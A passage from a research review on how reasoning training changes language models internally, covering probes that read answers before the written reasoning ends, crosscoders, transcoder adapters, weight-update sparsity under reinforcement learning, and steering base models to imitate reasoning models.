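Some probes can predict a model's final answer long before the model writes it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. At successive points in each reasoning trace, they compared three ways of predicting the final choice:

- A probe read the activations for all the text so far.
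- The researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.
- Another language model read the text so far and judged whether it indicated a final answer.

On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the text-reading model could identify the choice only later. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the text-reading model improved as the trace grew, with zero meaning equal rates. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the model once the probe was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

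Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU traces "performative" because the model keeps writing out reasoning after it has effectively settled on an answer. The forced answers support this, since the model itself could already produce the answer. But the text-reading model was only a partial text baseline, because the researchers allowed it to say that no answer was indicated yet so that it wouldn't solve the question from its own knowledge. A reader who knew the subject could often have predicted R1's choice from the question alone.

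The kind of probe also matters. Linear probes on a single token performed near chance in this study, so Boppana and colleagues used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each earlier token. Han and colleagues used a similar probe on Qwen3-8B, with thinking on and MMLU questions, and their earlier result reversed. The final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate to be named. They could not identify the cause because the model, task, probe and token positions had all changed. A plausible explanation is that a model can often recall the answer to an MMLU question in a single forward pass but has to work through the candidate puzzles step by step.

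Other studies also found that the timing depends on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested yes-or-no questions with a probe that compares the activations at the last token before the reasoning with the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers. According to Han and colleagues' literature review, the probe could read answers before the reasoning began, and altering the activations could change those answers. In *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, a probe for whether a model would act or abstain scored only 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, about the same as a text baseline's 0.63. Its score rose to 0.98 at the end, when the activations may have reflected the explanation already written.

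None of these results shows an effect of reasoning training, because the studies did not compare each reasoning model with its base model. A base model's internal states may encode the answers to easy recall questions just as early. Running Boppana and colleagues' three methods on R1 and DeepSeek-V3-Base, giving both models R1's traces, would test this.

### The path of the activations through a solution

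Other researchers compare how activations change from one step to the next. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) turned each solution into a graph. They averaged the activations over each line of text and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. One cluster contained mostly multiplications, for example, and another contained lines beginning with "Wait". Each cluster is a point in the graph, and each move from one line to the next connects two points.

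Minegishi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DeepSeek's distilled version of it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The distilled model's graphs returned to earlier clusters more often, averaging about five returns per solution. They also had larger diameters, where diameter is the distance between the farthest connected points. The researchers interpret these differences as broader exploration and more reconsideration.

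But each graph came from the model's own text, and longer texts produce more loops. A 10-line solution that jumped at random among 200 clusters would return to an earlier one about one time in six, while a 100-line solution would almost certainly do so. Some loops had nothing to do with better reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter distilled model had loops in every AIME solution, which Minegishi and colleagues attribute partly to language switching. The diameters are also hard to compare across models, because they depend on the overall size of the activations as well as the path. The graphs show how the two models' solutions differ, but not that the distilled model would represent the same solution more richly.

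In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison using three versions of Llama 3.1 8B (the base model, the chat model and DeepSeek's distilled model). They asked all three to label their steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, then trained linear probes to identify the coming step from the activations just before its label.

The structure was already present in the base model. Probes trained on one version usually worked on the others with more than 90% accuracy, which is good evidence that the models represent step numbers similarly. The distilled model's third, fourth and fifth steps were somewhat harder to tell apart. However, the step number is very limited information about reasoning, and in this format a reader could get it from the previous label.

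Sun and colleagues found one apparent advantage for the distilled model. Probes on its lowest layer detected with more than 99% accuracy that the final answer was about to appear, compared with 93% for the base model and 80% for the chat model. They conclude that reasoning training makes the model's activations reach an "ending" state at earlier layers. But activations in the lowest layer depend mostly on the current token, so the distilled model may produce a more distinctive token before its final answer. Running all three models on the same solutions would show whether the difference remains.

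Probes predicted correctness much less reliably than step number. Sun and colleagues tested correctness prediction only on the chat model, where a probe trained on GSM8K reached an AUROC of 0.87. The score fell to 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU and 0.60 on GSM8K solutions written without the fixed format. Even if a probe on the distilled model had scored higher on GSM8K, the result might not have held for other problems or solution formats.

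### Which comparisons are still missing

The table grades the studies that probed both reasoning models and ordinary ones. "Partly" means that a study ran the test on only some of its models or measures, or that the result held only in some cases.

| Study | Identical text | Equal probes | Beats text baseline | New problems | Change alters answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes | Not tested | Partly | Not tested |
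| Yuan and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No clear benefit |
| Lugoloobi and Russell | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Yes | Partly |
| Minegishi and colleagues | No | Same clustering method | Not tested | Same pattern on three benchmarks | Not tested |
| Sun and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

In the table, only Lugoloobi and Russell's study gave its models the same text, and it measured the difficulty of the problem rather than the progress of the reasoning. They intervened on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and moving its activations towards "easy" raised accuracy, partly by stopping the model from repeating itself. This intervention therefore doesn't show whether a reasoning model uses information about difficulty more than its base does.

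In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) came close to running the missing experiment. They studied which steps in a reasoning trace the model needs to reach the right answer. Probes on the activations distinguished these steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. Several classifiers that read only the text did worse, including one fine-tuned for the task with access to all the preceding text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at most 60%, but it had no labeled examples to learn from.

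One model then read another model's traces. Probes on the reader's activations could predict which steps were important for the model that wrote them, and a model with random weights served as a control. This design holds the text fixed, but all five models were reasoning models. Repeating the experiment with a base model as the reader would show whether the information about important steps comes from reasoning training or was already available after pretraining.

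Olmo 3 would be a practical choice because Olmo-3-7B-Think was one of the five models and its base model is public. The base model's mid-training data included reasoning traces, so researchers would also need a checkpoint from before that stage. To test whether the reasoning model uses the encoded importance of a step more than the base model does, they could make the same change to it in each model and compare how often the final answer changes.

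## Comparing features and weights before and after reasoning training

A probe detects only what its training labels describe, so researchers must already know what to look for. Other methods split a model's activations or computations into thousands of features without labels, and researchers can then check which features differ between a base model and a reasoning model. Most features are shared, and distillation changes more of them than reinforcement learning does. Showing that a feature is new is much harder, because a difference can also arise when the reasoning model uses an old feature more strongly or in other places.

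### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a model's activations using only a few active features at a time. Its input is x, the list of activations at one layer and one token. It computes

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b)
x̂ = W_dec · f

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f may have 30,000 entries, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. If only three features are active, with strengths 4, 2 and 1, the copy x̂ is four times the first direction plus twice the second plus the third. Training minimizes

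|x − x̂|² + λ · (a penalty that grows with the strengths in f)

so the autoencoder has to copy accurately with few features. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "multiplication" or "self-correction".

The names given to features can be wrong. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for high-reward and low-reward solutions. A small subset of the 16,384 features separated the two groups well and could have been mistaken for "good reasoning" features. But a classifier that read only the text also separated the groups, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83. Using only a solution's length and whether it had a closed reasoning block and a boxed answer gave an AUROC of 0.70. Boxed answers appeared in 99% of high-reward solutions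 and 69% of low-reward ones, so the features mostly marked whether a solution was finished.

### Crosscoders

Two autoencoders trained separately on two models produce two unrelated lists of features. A crosscoder avoids this by reading both models' activations on the same text and producing a single list f. Each feature has one direction for rebuilding the base model's activations and another for the reasoning model's. The loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a penalty, which for each feature is its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. Researchers compare the lengths:

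relative norm = |d_reasoning| / (|d_base| + |d_reasoning|)

A value of 0.5 means that the feature matters equally for both models. A feature described as found only in the reasoning model usually has a value close to 1, which means the crosscoder could rebuild the base model's activations without that feature.

A relative norm of 1 does not prove that the base model lacks a feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which the sparsity penalty creates false "new" features. The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 2.0 to the reasoning model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's, and the penalty weight λ is 0.8. Recording the base model's share would add 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.3² = 0.09 to the reconstruction error. The total loss is therefore lowest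 when the base model's direction has length zero. The relative norm is then 1, even though the base model has the feature.

In the second case, the crosscoder rebuilds the same concept in the base model from other features, without increasing the training loss. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features that pointed in exactly the same direction, although one was labeled base-only and the other chat-only.

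They developed a check for both errors that measures how well a supposedly new feature explains the base model's activations after rescaling. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder labeled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most failed this check. A method called BatchTopK fixes this by dropping the penalty on length and keeping only the strongest features in each batch of text. Most of the features it labeled as exclusive passed the check, and they also had more effect on behavior. Adding the half with the highest relative norms to the base model's activations closed 50% of the gap in output probabilities over the first few tokens of a response, while adding the other half closed 6%.

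Even the corrected crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different text, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge.

An alternative design reserves some features for each model from the start. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that this isolates exclusive features better than a standard crosscoder. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) applied the design to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on tool use. The reserved features captured the strongest differences but not the whole change in ability. The study also found that passing the original model's activations through a jointly trained crosscoder improved that model's tool use by 6.8 percentage points without fine-tuning. A crosscoder can therefore carry some of one model's ability into the other,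 which complicates experiments that use a crosscoder to modify a base model.

### Crosscoder studies of distilled models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the versions of them that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and was trained on equal parts R1 reasoning traces and general text. The base and distilled models shared most features, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially as they became more specific to either model. Some of the features most specific to the distilled models corresponded to self-correction and to checking a calculation.

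Baek and Tegmark then switched off features that often fired on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". The distilled model became much less likely to write those words, while the base model hardly changed. The choice of features partly explains this difference, because they switched off only features with a relative norm above 0.5, which by definition have a longer direction in the distilled model than in the base model. Their crosscoders also used the type of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticized, so some of the features specific to the distilled models may be artifacts.

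One of their measurements bears more directly on whether a distilled model organizes its information better. In a well-organized representation, the step from "man" to "woman" should resemble the step from "king" to "queen". The 14-billion-parameter distilled model came closer to this pattern than its base model in every category of word pairs, but at 1.5 billion parameters the base model usually did better. The test covered only relations between single words and did not involve reasoning.

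In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B model just before it writes "wait". They estimated how much each of 32,768 crosscoder features raised or lowered the probability of that word, then examined the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most. Surprisingly, the label "found only in the reasoning model" was more common among the features that lowered the probability than among those that raised it. Adding some of these features during generation made the model return to an earlier step, express uncertainty or wrap up. Distillation therefore seems to have affected what the model writes instead of "wait" as well as its use of the word, although Troitskii and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the labels.

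More reasoning-like text did not consistently improve accuracy. Troitskii and colleagues added four of the features, one at a time, while the model solved 100 MATH-500 problems. The responses became 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy was 81% without an added feature, and 84%, 81%, 79% and 61% with the four features.

### Transcoder adapters

Crosscoders compare activations, so they can show that two models differ at some layer but not which computation caused the difference. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the change in computation directly. They start from the reasoning model, replace its feed-forward networks with the base model's, and add a small network T, the adapter, beside each one:

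new output = base model's feed-forward output + T(x)
T(x) = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

Training updates only the adapters. The loss penalizes differences from the reasoning model in the next-token probabilities and in the activations at every layer. It also tests whether each layer's output still works when passed through the other model's remaining layers. A sparsity penalty limits the number of active features.

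Every adapter feature therefore describes something that training changed, so researchers don't need a relative norm to pick out the new features. But a feature shows only the inputs on which training changed the output. The base model may already have represented what the feature responds to, and Hu and colleagues note that some changes could be superficial, such as a slight rescaling of an existing output.

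They trained adapters for two pairs of models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek's distilled version of it, and Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. The table shows how often the most likely next token under each version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B differed from the distilled model's.

| Version | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Distilled model with the base model's feed-forward networks | 28.5% |
| The same, with the sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
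| The same, with the densest adapter | 9.2% |
| The same, with the feed-forward networks fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

The last row reflects a practical limit, because the training text came from QwQ-32B but the distilled model had learned from R1. The text did match in the larger pair, and there the adapters nearly reproduced QwQ-32B's benchmark accuracy.

On four mathematics and science benchmarks, the version in the second row averaged 29.4%, with responses of about 1,200 tokens. Adding a fairly sparse adapter raised the average score to 55.2% and the response length to 7,200 tokens. Hu and colleagues conclude that changes to attention alone cannot explain the reasoning behavior. They are probably right, but nearly a third of the responses without an adapter degenerated into repetition, so the low score may partly reflect a mismatch between the two models' parts. The experiments also always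 paired the adapter with the reasoning model's attention layers, so they don't show whether the feed-forward changes would be enough on their own.

### What distillation changed in the 7B model

Hu and colleagues used a language model to sort that adapter's features by the text that activated them, then removed each kind from the adapter.

| Kind of feature | Share | Change in accuracy when removed | Change in response length when removed |
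|---|---|---|---|
| General language, such as punctuation and common words | 48% | −2.7 points | −2,240 tokens |
| Subject matter, such as mathematical notation and code | 37% | −1.7 points | −1,186 tokens |
| Reasoning behavior, such as hesitating or revisiting an assumption | 9% | −2.9 points | −4,422 tokens |

So most of what distillation changed has no obvious connection to the style of a reasoning model. Hu and colleagues emphasize that the language and subject features have a larger effect on accuracy relative to their effect on length. But removing the reasoning features reduced accuracy the most in absolute terms, even though there were far fewer of them.

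A tiny group of 811 features, which respond almost exclusively to the formatting tokens around the prompt, had a much larger effect. With only these features in the adapter, average accuracy was 46.5%, about two thirds of the way from 29.4% to 55.2%, and responses averaged only 1,500 tokens. Some of the gain probably came from fewer broken responses, but the result still resembles that of the cue experiments, in which a change at the very start of an answer determined how well the model solved the problem.

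The same 811 features help produce hesitation words such as "wait" and "hmm". Hu and colleagues traced one case in which the model correctly concluded that two numbers add up to 70 and then wrote "Wait". The adapter features mainly responsible were the formatting features and those that directly promote hesitation words. Neither the answer, 70, nor any adapter feature for checking or doubt contributed noticeably. The changes that distillation made to the feed-forward networks therefore seem to trigger the word automatically. The base model's own layers may still do some checking, which this method would not detect.

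Together, the two kinds come to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Hu and colleagues tested them in both directions:

- Removing both kinds from the full adapter lowered the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and cut response length by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and GPQA Diamond and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025.
- Adding both kinds to the model without an adapter restored the full frequency of "wait" and about three quarters of the response length. Adding either kind alone had little effect.

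Changing these features had a larger effect than changing 50,000 randomly chosen ones. When Hu and colleagues suppressed them in the distilled model itself, its responses also became shorter, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy.

This is strong evidence that much of the length of the distilled model's responses comes from a habit of hesitating that easier problems don't require. The drop on AIME suggests that hesitation is useful on harder problems. The adapter features behind "Wait" depend mainly on information that the base model already computes, so the drop is not evidence of a new ability to detect mistakes.

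### Feature changes under reinforcement learning

A distilled model learns from its teacher's text, so these case studies cannot show what RLVR does. For *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same data, one by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces and the other by reinforcement learning. They compared the models using crosscoders, including one that read a base model and both its trained versions at once.

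Fine-tuning produced many features with a relative norm above 0.8 and left others that only the base model used. Reinforcement learning produced very few of either kind. The crosscoders were trained with the penalty that Minder and colleagues criticized, which tends to make features falsely appear new. This may have inflated the count for fine-tuning, but it makes the low count for reinforcement learning more convincing.

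Shi and colleagues also report that the 50 most distinctive features stayed largely the same throughout fine-tuning but changed from one checkpoint to the next during reinforcement learning. They interpret this as continued exploration. It could also be noise, because when nearly all features score close to 0.5, small errors can change which 50 rank highest.

They then looked for features behind the improvement on general-knowledge questions, which the mathematics training did not cover. Using questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, they found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger that were consistently more active after training. Setting these to zero made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions. Raising them in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the wrong answers.

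Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the necessary knowledge and lacked a signal to use it. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Switching at random to another option would correct about a third of the four-option questions that the base model got wrong, and the smaller model's gains were between 21% and 38%. The main results include no comparison with randomly chosen features. The base model was also poorly prompted. It scored 26.0% on MATH-500, while Zhang and colleagues got 71.1% from the same model in a chat format, so some of the features may control how the model presents its answers.

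### Formatting first, then a little reasoning

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* explicitly separates presentation from reasoning. The researchers trained one autoencoder on pooled activations from before reinforcement learning and from every checkpoint, then kept it fixed so that each feature had the same direction throughout. They measured how much each feature's average strength changed. The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had already learned to follow instructions, so it is not a base model.

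Over 600 steps of GRPO, only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially. The largest changes were near the output, in layer 27 of 28. Features for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas became stronger, while features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker. Most of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

The reward required a particular answer format, so the researchers graded each response with and without that requirement. They also added the strengthened features to the original model's activations.

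| Model | Correct, in the required format | Correct, in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before, with the strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Accuracy more than tripled after training by the strict measure, but rose by only 3.3 points, which is within the measurement error, when correct answers in any format were counted. In one example, the model computed the correct answer, 7, both before and after training, but put it in the required tags only after training.

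Training for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate raised accuracy further, to 40.8% for answers in any format, compared with 30.0% for the original model in that test. However, the base model could already solve the 29 problems in the study's repeated-sampling check on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with an average success rate of 23.5% per sample before training.

The researchers also identified a small set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But forcing the arithmetic features to stay active in the untrained model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added. These features normally stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the untrained model. The researchers suggest that arithmetic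 depends on a computation the model has to sustain, which adding the features at a constant strength cannot replace. The choice of layer may matter too, since a feature added just before the output has little computation left to influence.

These results limit how much new representation short reinforcement learning could have created in this model, but they don't rule out new features. The autoencoder left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a new feature could be in that half. The same formatting pattern also appeared in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but causal tests on those models were inconclusive.

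### Attention heads that become active

Training also changes which attention heads influence the output. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, estimated how much each connection inside a model affects its next-token probabilities and kept the strongest. They call a head "emergent" if it appears in this selection only after training. Emergent heads already exist in the base model and become influential during training.

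The pattern matches Shi and colleagues' findings. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on reasoning traces, many attention heads emerged, about half of them within 100 steps, and most remained. During GRPO, few emerged, and the set kept changing as the reward rose and fell.

It is less clear that the emergent heads are responsible for the reasoning. In DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching off several of them lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question out of 30, and the AIME 2025 score from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, switching off emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%, and switching off heads that mattered only in the base model raised it by the same amount.

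Park and colleagues also used different text to select heads in each model. They used typical openings of the base model's answers for the base model and openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model. Some heads may count as emergent because they respond to that style of writing, and the base model might use them too if given the same opening.

### How many weights change

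Reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's stored weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged (86% in R1-Zero), while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread across nearly all layers. When the researchers repeated a training run and updated only the weights that had changed in the original run, every weight ended within 0.0001 of its original final value.

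Reinforcement learning changed 14% of R1-Zero's 671 billion weights, which is still a large number, some 94 billion. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the updates to the weight matrices had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they could affect activations in almost every direction.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the earlier test for unchanged weights was unreliable because it used the same tolerance for large and small weights. With a corrected test, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after fine-tuning and distillation.

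| Starting model | Training added | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Distillation from R1 | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, second version | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO on mathematics | 79.9% |

ProRL's long training left the fewest weights unchanged of any reinforcement learning run examined. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise found that the share of unchanged weights falls as training continues.

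Much of the apparent sparsity in weight updates comes from rounding. Most models store weights in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.05 can change only in steps of about 0.00024, so an update of 0.0001 disappears when the software stores the result. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning needs small learning rates to stay stable, which makes most updates too small to survive rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished.

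Rounding doesn't determine which weights change, however. Across five reinforcement learning runs from the same distilled model, with different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights overlapped more than expected by chance (0.58 against about 0.43 in one layer, where 1 means identical sets). Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the structure that pretraining gave the model. They also found that reinforcement learning mostly avoids the weights that contribute most to each matrix's dominant directions, while fine-tuning targets them. This fits the smaller feature changes that Shi and colleagues observed.

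The number of unchanged weights is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Zhu and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that storing weights at higher precision removes most of the sparsity of the weight changes without improving task performance. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce equally capable models whether the recorded changes include a small share of the weights or nearly all of them.

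## Reproducing a reasoning model by steering its base model

Crosscoders and adapters show where a base model and a reasoning model differ, while steering tests what the base model can do. Researchers add a direction to the base model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. If the model then starts to check its work, its existing weights must be able to do the checking. Results so far suggest that steering can reproduce much of what reinforcement learning adds but little of what distillation adds. However, the best-known experiment uses the reasoning model at every token, which complicates this conclusion.

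### How a steering vector works

The simplest steering vector is a difference of averages. Researchers collect activations at one layer from places where a behavior occurs, and subtract the average over text in general:

v = mean(h where the behavior occurs) − mean(h everywhere)

While the model writes, they add the vector to its activations at that layer:

h′ = h + α · v

where α sets the strength. If the activations contained only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) where the behavior occurs and (1, 1.5) everywhere, the vector would be (2, −0.5). With α = 2, steering would add 4 to the first number and subtract 1 from the second. Researchers can also train a vector, adjusting its numbers until the model's output changes as they want.

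Unlike probing, steering changes the activations, so a change in behavior must come from the intervention. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the researchers may have picked the wrong layer or strength. A success also needs checking if the vector came from the reasoning model, because the vector may add some of that model's knowledge to the base model.

### A backtracking direction that the base model does not use

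In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed a vector for backtracking from a base model's activations. DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B model wrote 300 reasoning traces, and GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences in them. Ward and colleagues then ran the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same traces and took its layer 10 activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each marked sentence. The vector therefore reflects what came before the word "Wait" rather than the word itself.

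Adding this vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model did not. The same was true of a vector computed from the distilled model's activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents some concept that tends to precede backtracking, and that training taught the distilled model to backtrack in response to it. The difference in the models' behavior is better evidence for this than the similarity between their vectors, which is weak support on its own. One model was fine-tuned from the other and both read identical text, so their directions for almost any property of the text would be similar.

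Several controls make a trivial explanation less likely. The vector does not directly raise the probability of "wait". It also had a much larger effect than the average activation, random noise, or vectors for deduction and for restating the problem. But random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" somewhat more often, so part of the effect may be a general response to disturbed activations.

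It is still unclear what the direction represents. It is active throughout the text, including where no backtracking follows, and tests of whether it represents uncertainty were inconclusive. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a related effect with a direction for confidence. Without steering, a reasoning model moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 42 of 260 continuations. Steering towards confidence suppressed backtracking and made such recoveries rarer, while steering away from it made them slightly more common. Neither study shows that the two directions are the same.

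The base model's failure may also be specific to Llama. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters sometimes reflects on its own work without any reasoning training, though much less often than the distilled version. It also found that the model's activations differ between reflective text and other text. Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models, and they counted only two words, so they would have missed a base model that reconsidered a step using different words.

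### Building a hybrid of two models

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce whole solutions. They divide what a reasoning model learns into behaviors, such as planning a step or verifying a result, and the timing of those behaviors. Their hybrid takes the timing from the reasoning model and leaves the writing to the base model. They built it as follows:

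1. The reasoning model answered about 12,000 exam questions. The researchers averaged its activations over each sentence.
2. They trained sparse autoencoders on these averages. The ones they used for the hybrids had only 5 to 15 features, with at most three active per sentence. Each feature therefore had to cover a broad kind of sentence, and another language model gave it a name, such as "Planning Next Steps" or "Verifying Intermediate Steps".
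3. The base model read text written by the reasoning model. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the autoencoder assigned the position to a category.
4. The researchers trained one steering vector per category, along with a small network that sets the strength, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's token at those positions.

At each step in solving a new problem, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If the predictions match, the hybrid outputs that token. If they differ, the autoencoder assigns the reasoning model's activations to a category. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model generates the token.

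In one example, the task was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model answered incorrectly. The hybrid made an estimate, judged it too low, tried specific values and reached the correct answer, 17.

### From one headline number to two

The first version of the study, a 2025 preprint, reported that the hybrid recovered up to 91% of the gap between a base model and a reasoning model. The 91% came from steering Qwen2.5-32B towards QwQ-32B on MATH-500. In the version published at the ICML conference in 2026, the figure for the same pair is 14%.

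The two versions are hard to compare because both the steering method and the reasoning models' scores changed. In the preprint, steering strengths came from a fixed list, whereas in the later version a trained network sets them. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model scored 78.6% on MATH-500 in the preprint and 93.4% in the later version, which widens the gap that a hybrid has to close.

The 2026 version covers nine pairs and three mathematics benchmarks. Four of the reasoning models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to base models, and four are DeepSeek's distilled models. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average share of the gap recovered on all three benchmarks.

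| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | −2% |
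| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 20% |

Venhoff and colleagues summarize this as roughly 76% recovery for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. The distillation average is 11% only if it includes QwQ-32B; the four distilled models alone average 8%. An earlier abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* counted QwQ-32B among the models trained with reinforcement learning, which would lower their average to 65% on the final numbers. With either grouping, average recovery is much higher for reinforcement learning than for distillation.

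The cleanest comparison uses Qwen2.5-32B, because the two reasoning models share that base model and score almost equally well. Steering the base model adds 20.7 points on MATH-500 when the Open-Reasoner-Zero model guides it and 5.4 points when the distilled model does.

The title *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* is too broad for the paper's results. Its second half describes only the four models trained by reinforcement learning, all of which come from one project and start from Qwen2.5. For distilled models, the paper now concludes that training taught "genuinely new skills". This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that distillation, unlike RLVR, extends what a model can solve given many attempts.

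Even for models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovers only 49% to 60% of the gap in the two larger Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs, on MATH-500 and a second set of competition problems. The percentages are highest for the smallest model, where the whole gap on MATH-500 is 9.3 points.

### How much the reasoning model supplies

The hybrid still relies on the reasoning model, which reads every token. The reasoning model's predictions determine where to steer, and its activations determine the category. It also provided the text for training the vectors. Venhoff and colleagues tested which parts matter by replacing them with random ones in the 1.5B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs.

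| What they changed | Gap recovered in the two pairs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 77% in both |
| Random category at each position | 20% to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random vectors and random categories | −8% and −1% |
| Random positions | −8% in the 1.5B pair, 28% in the 32B pair |

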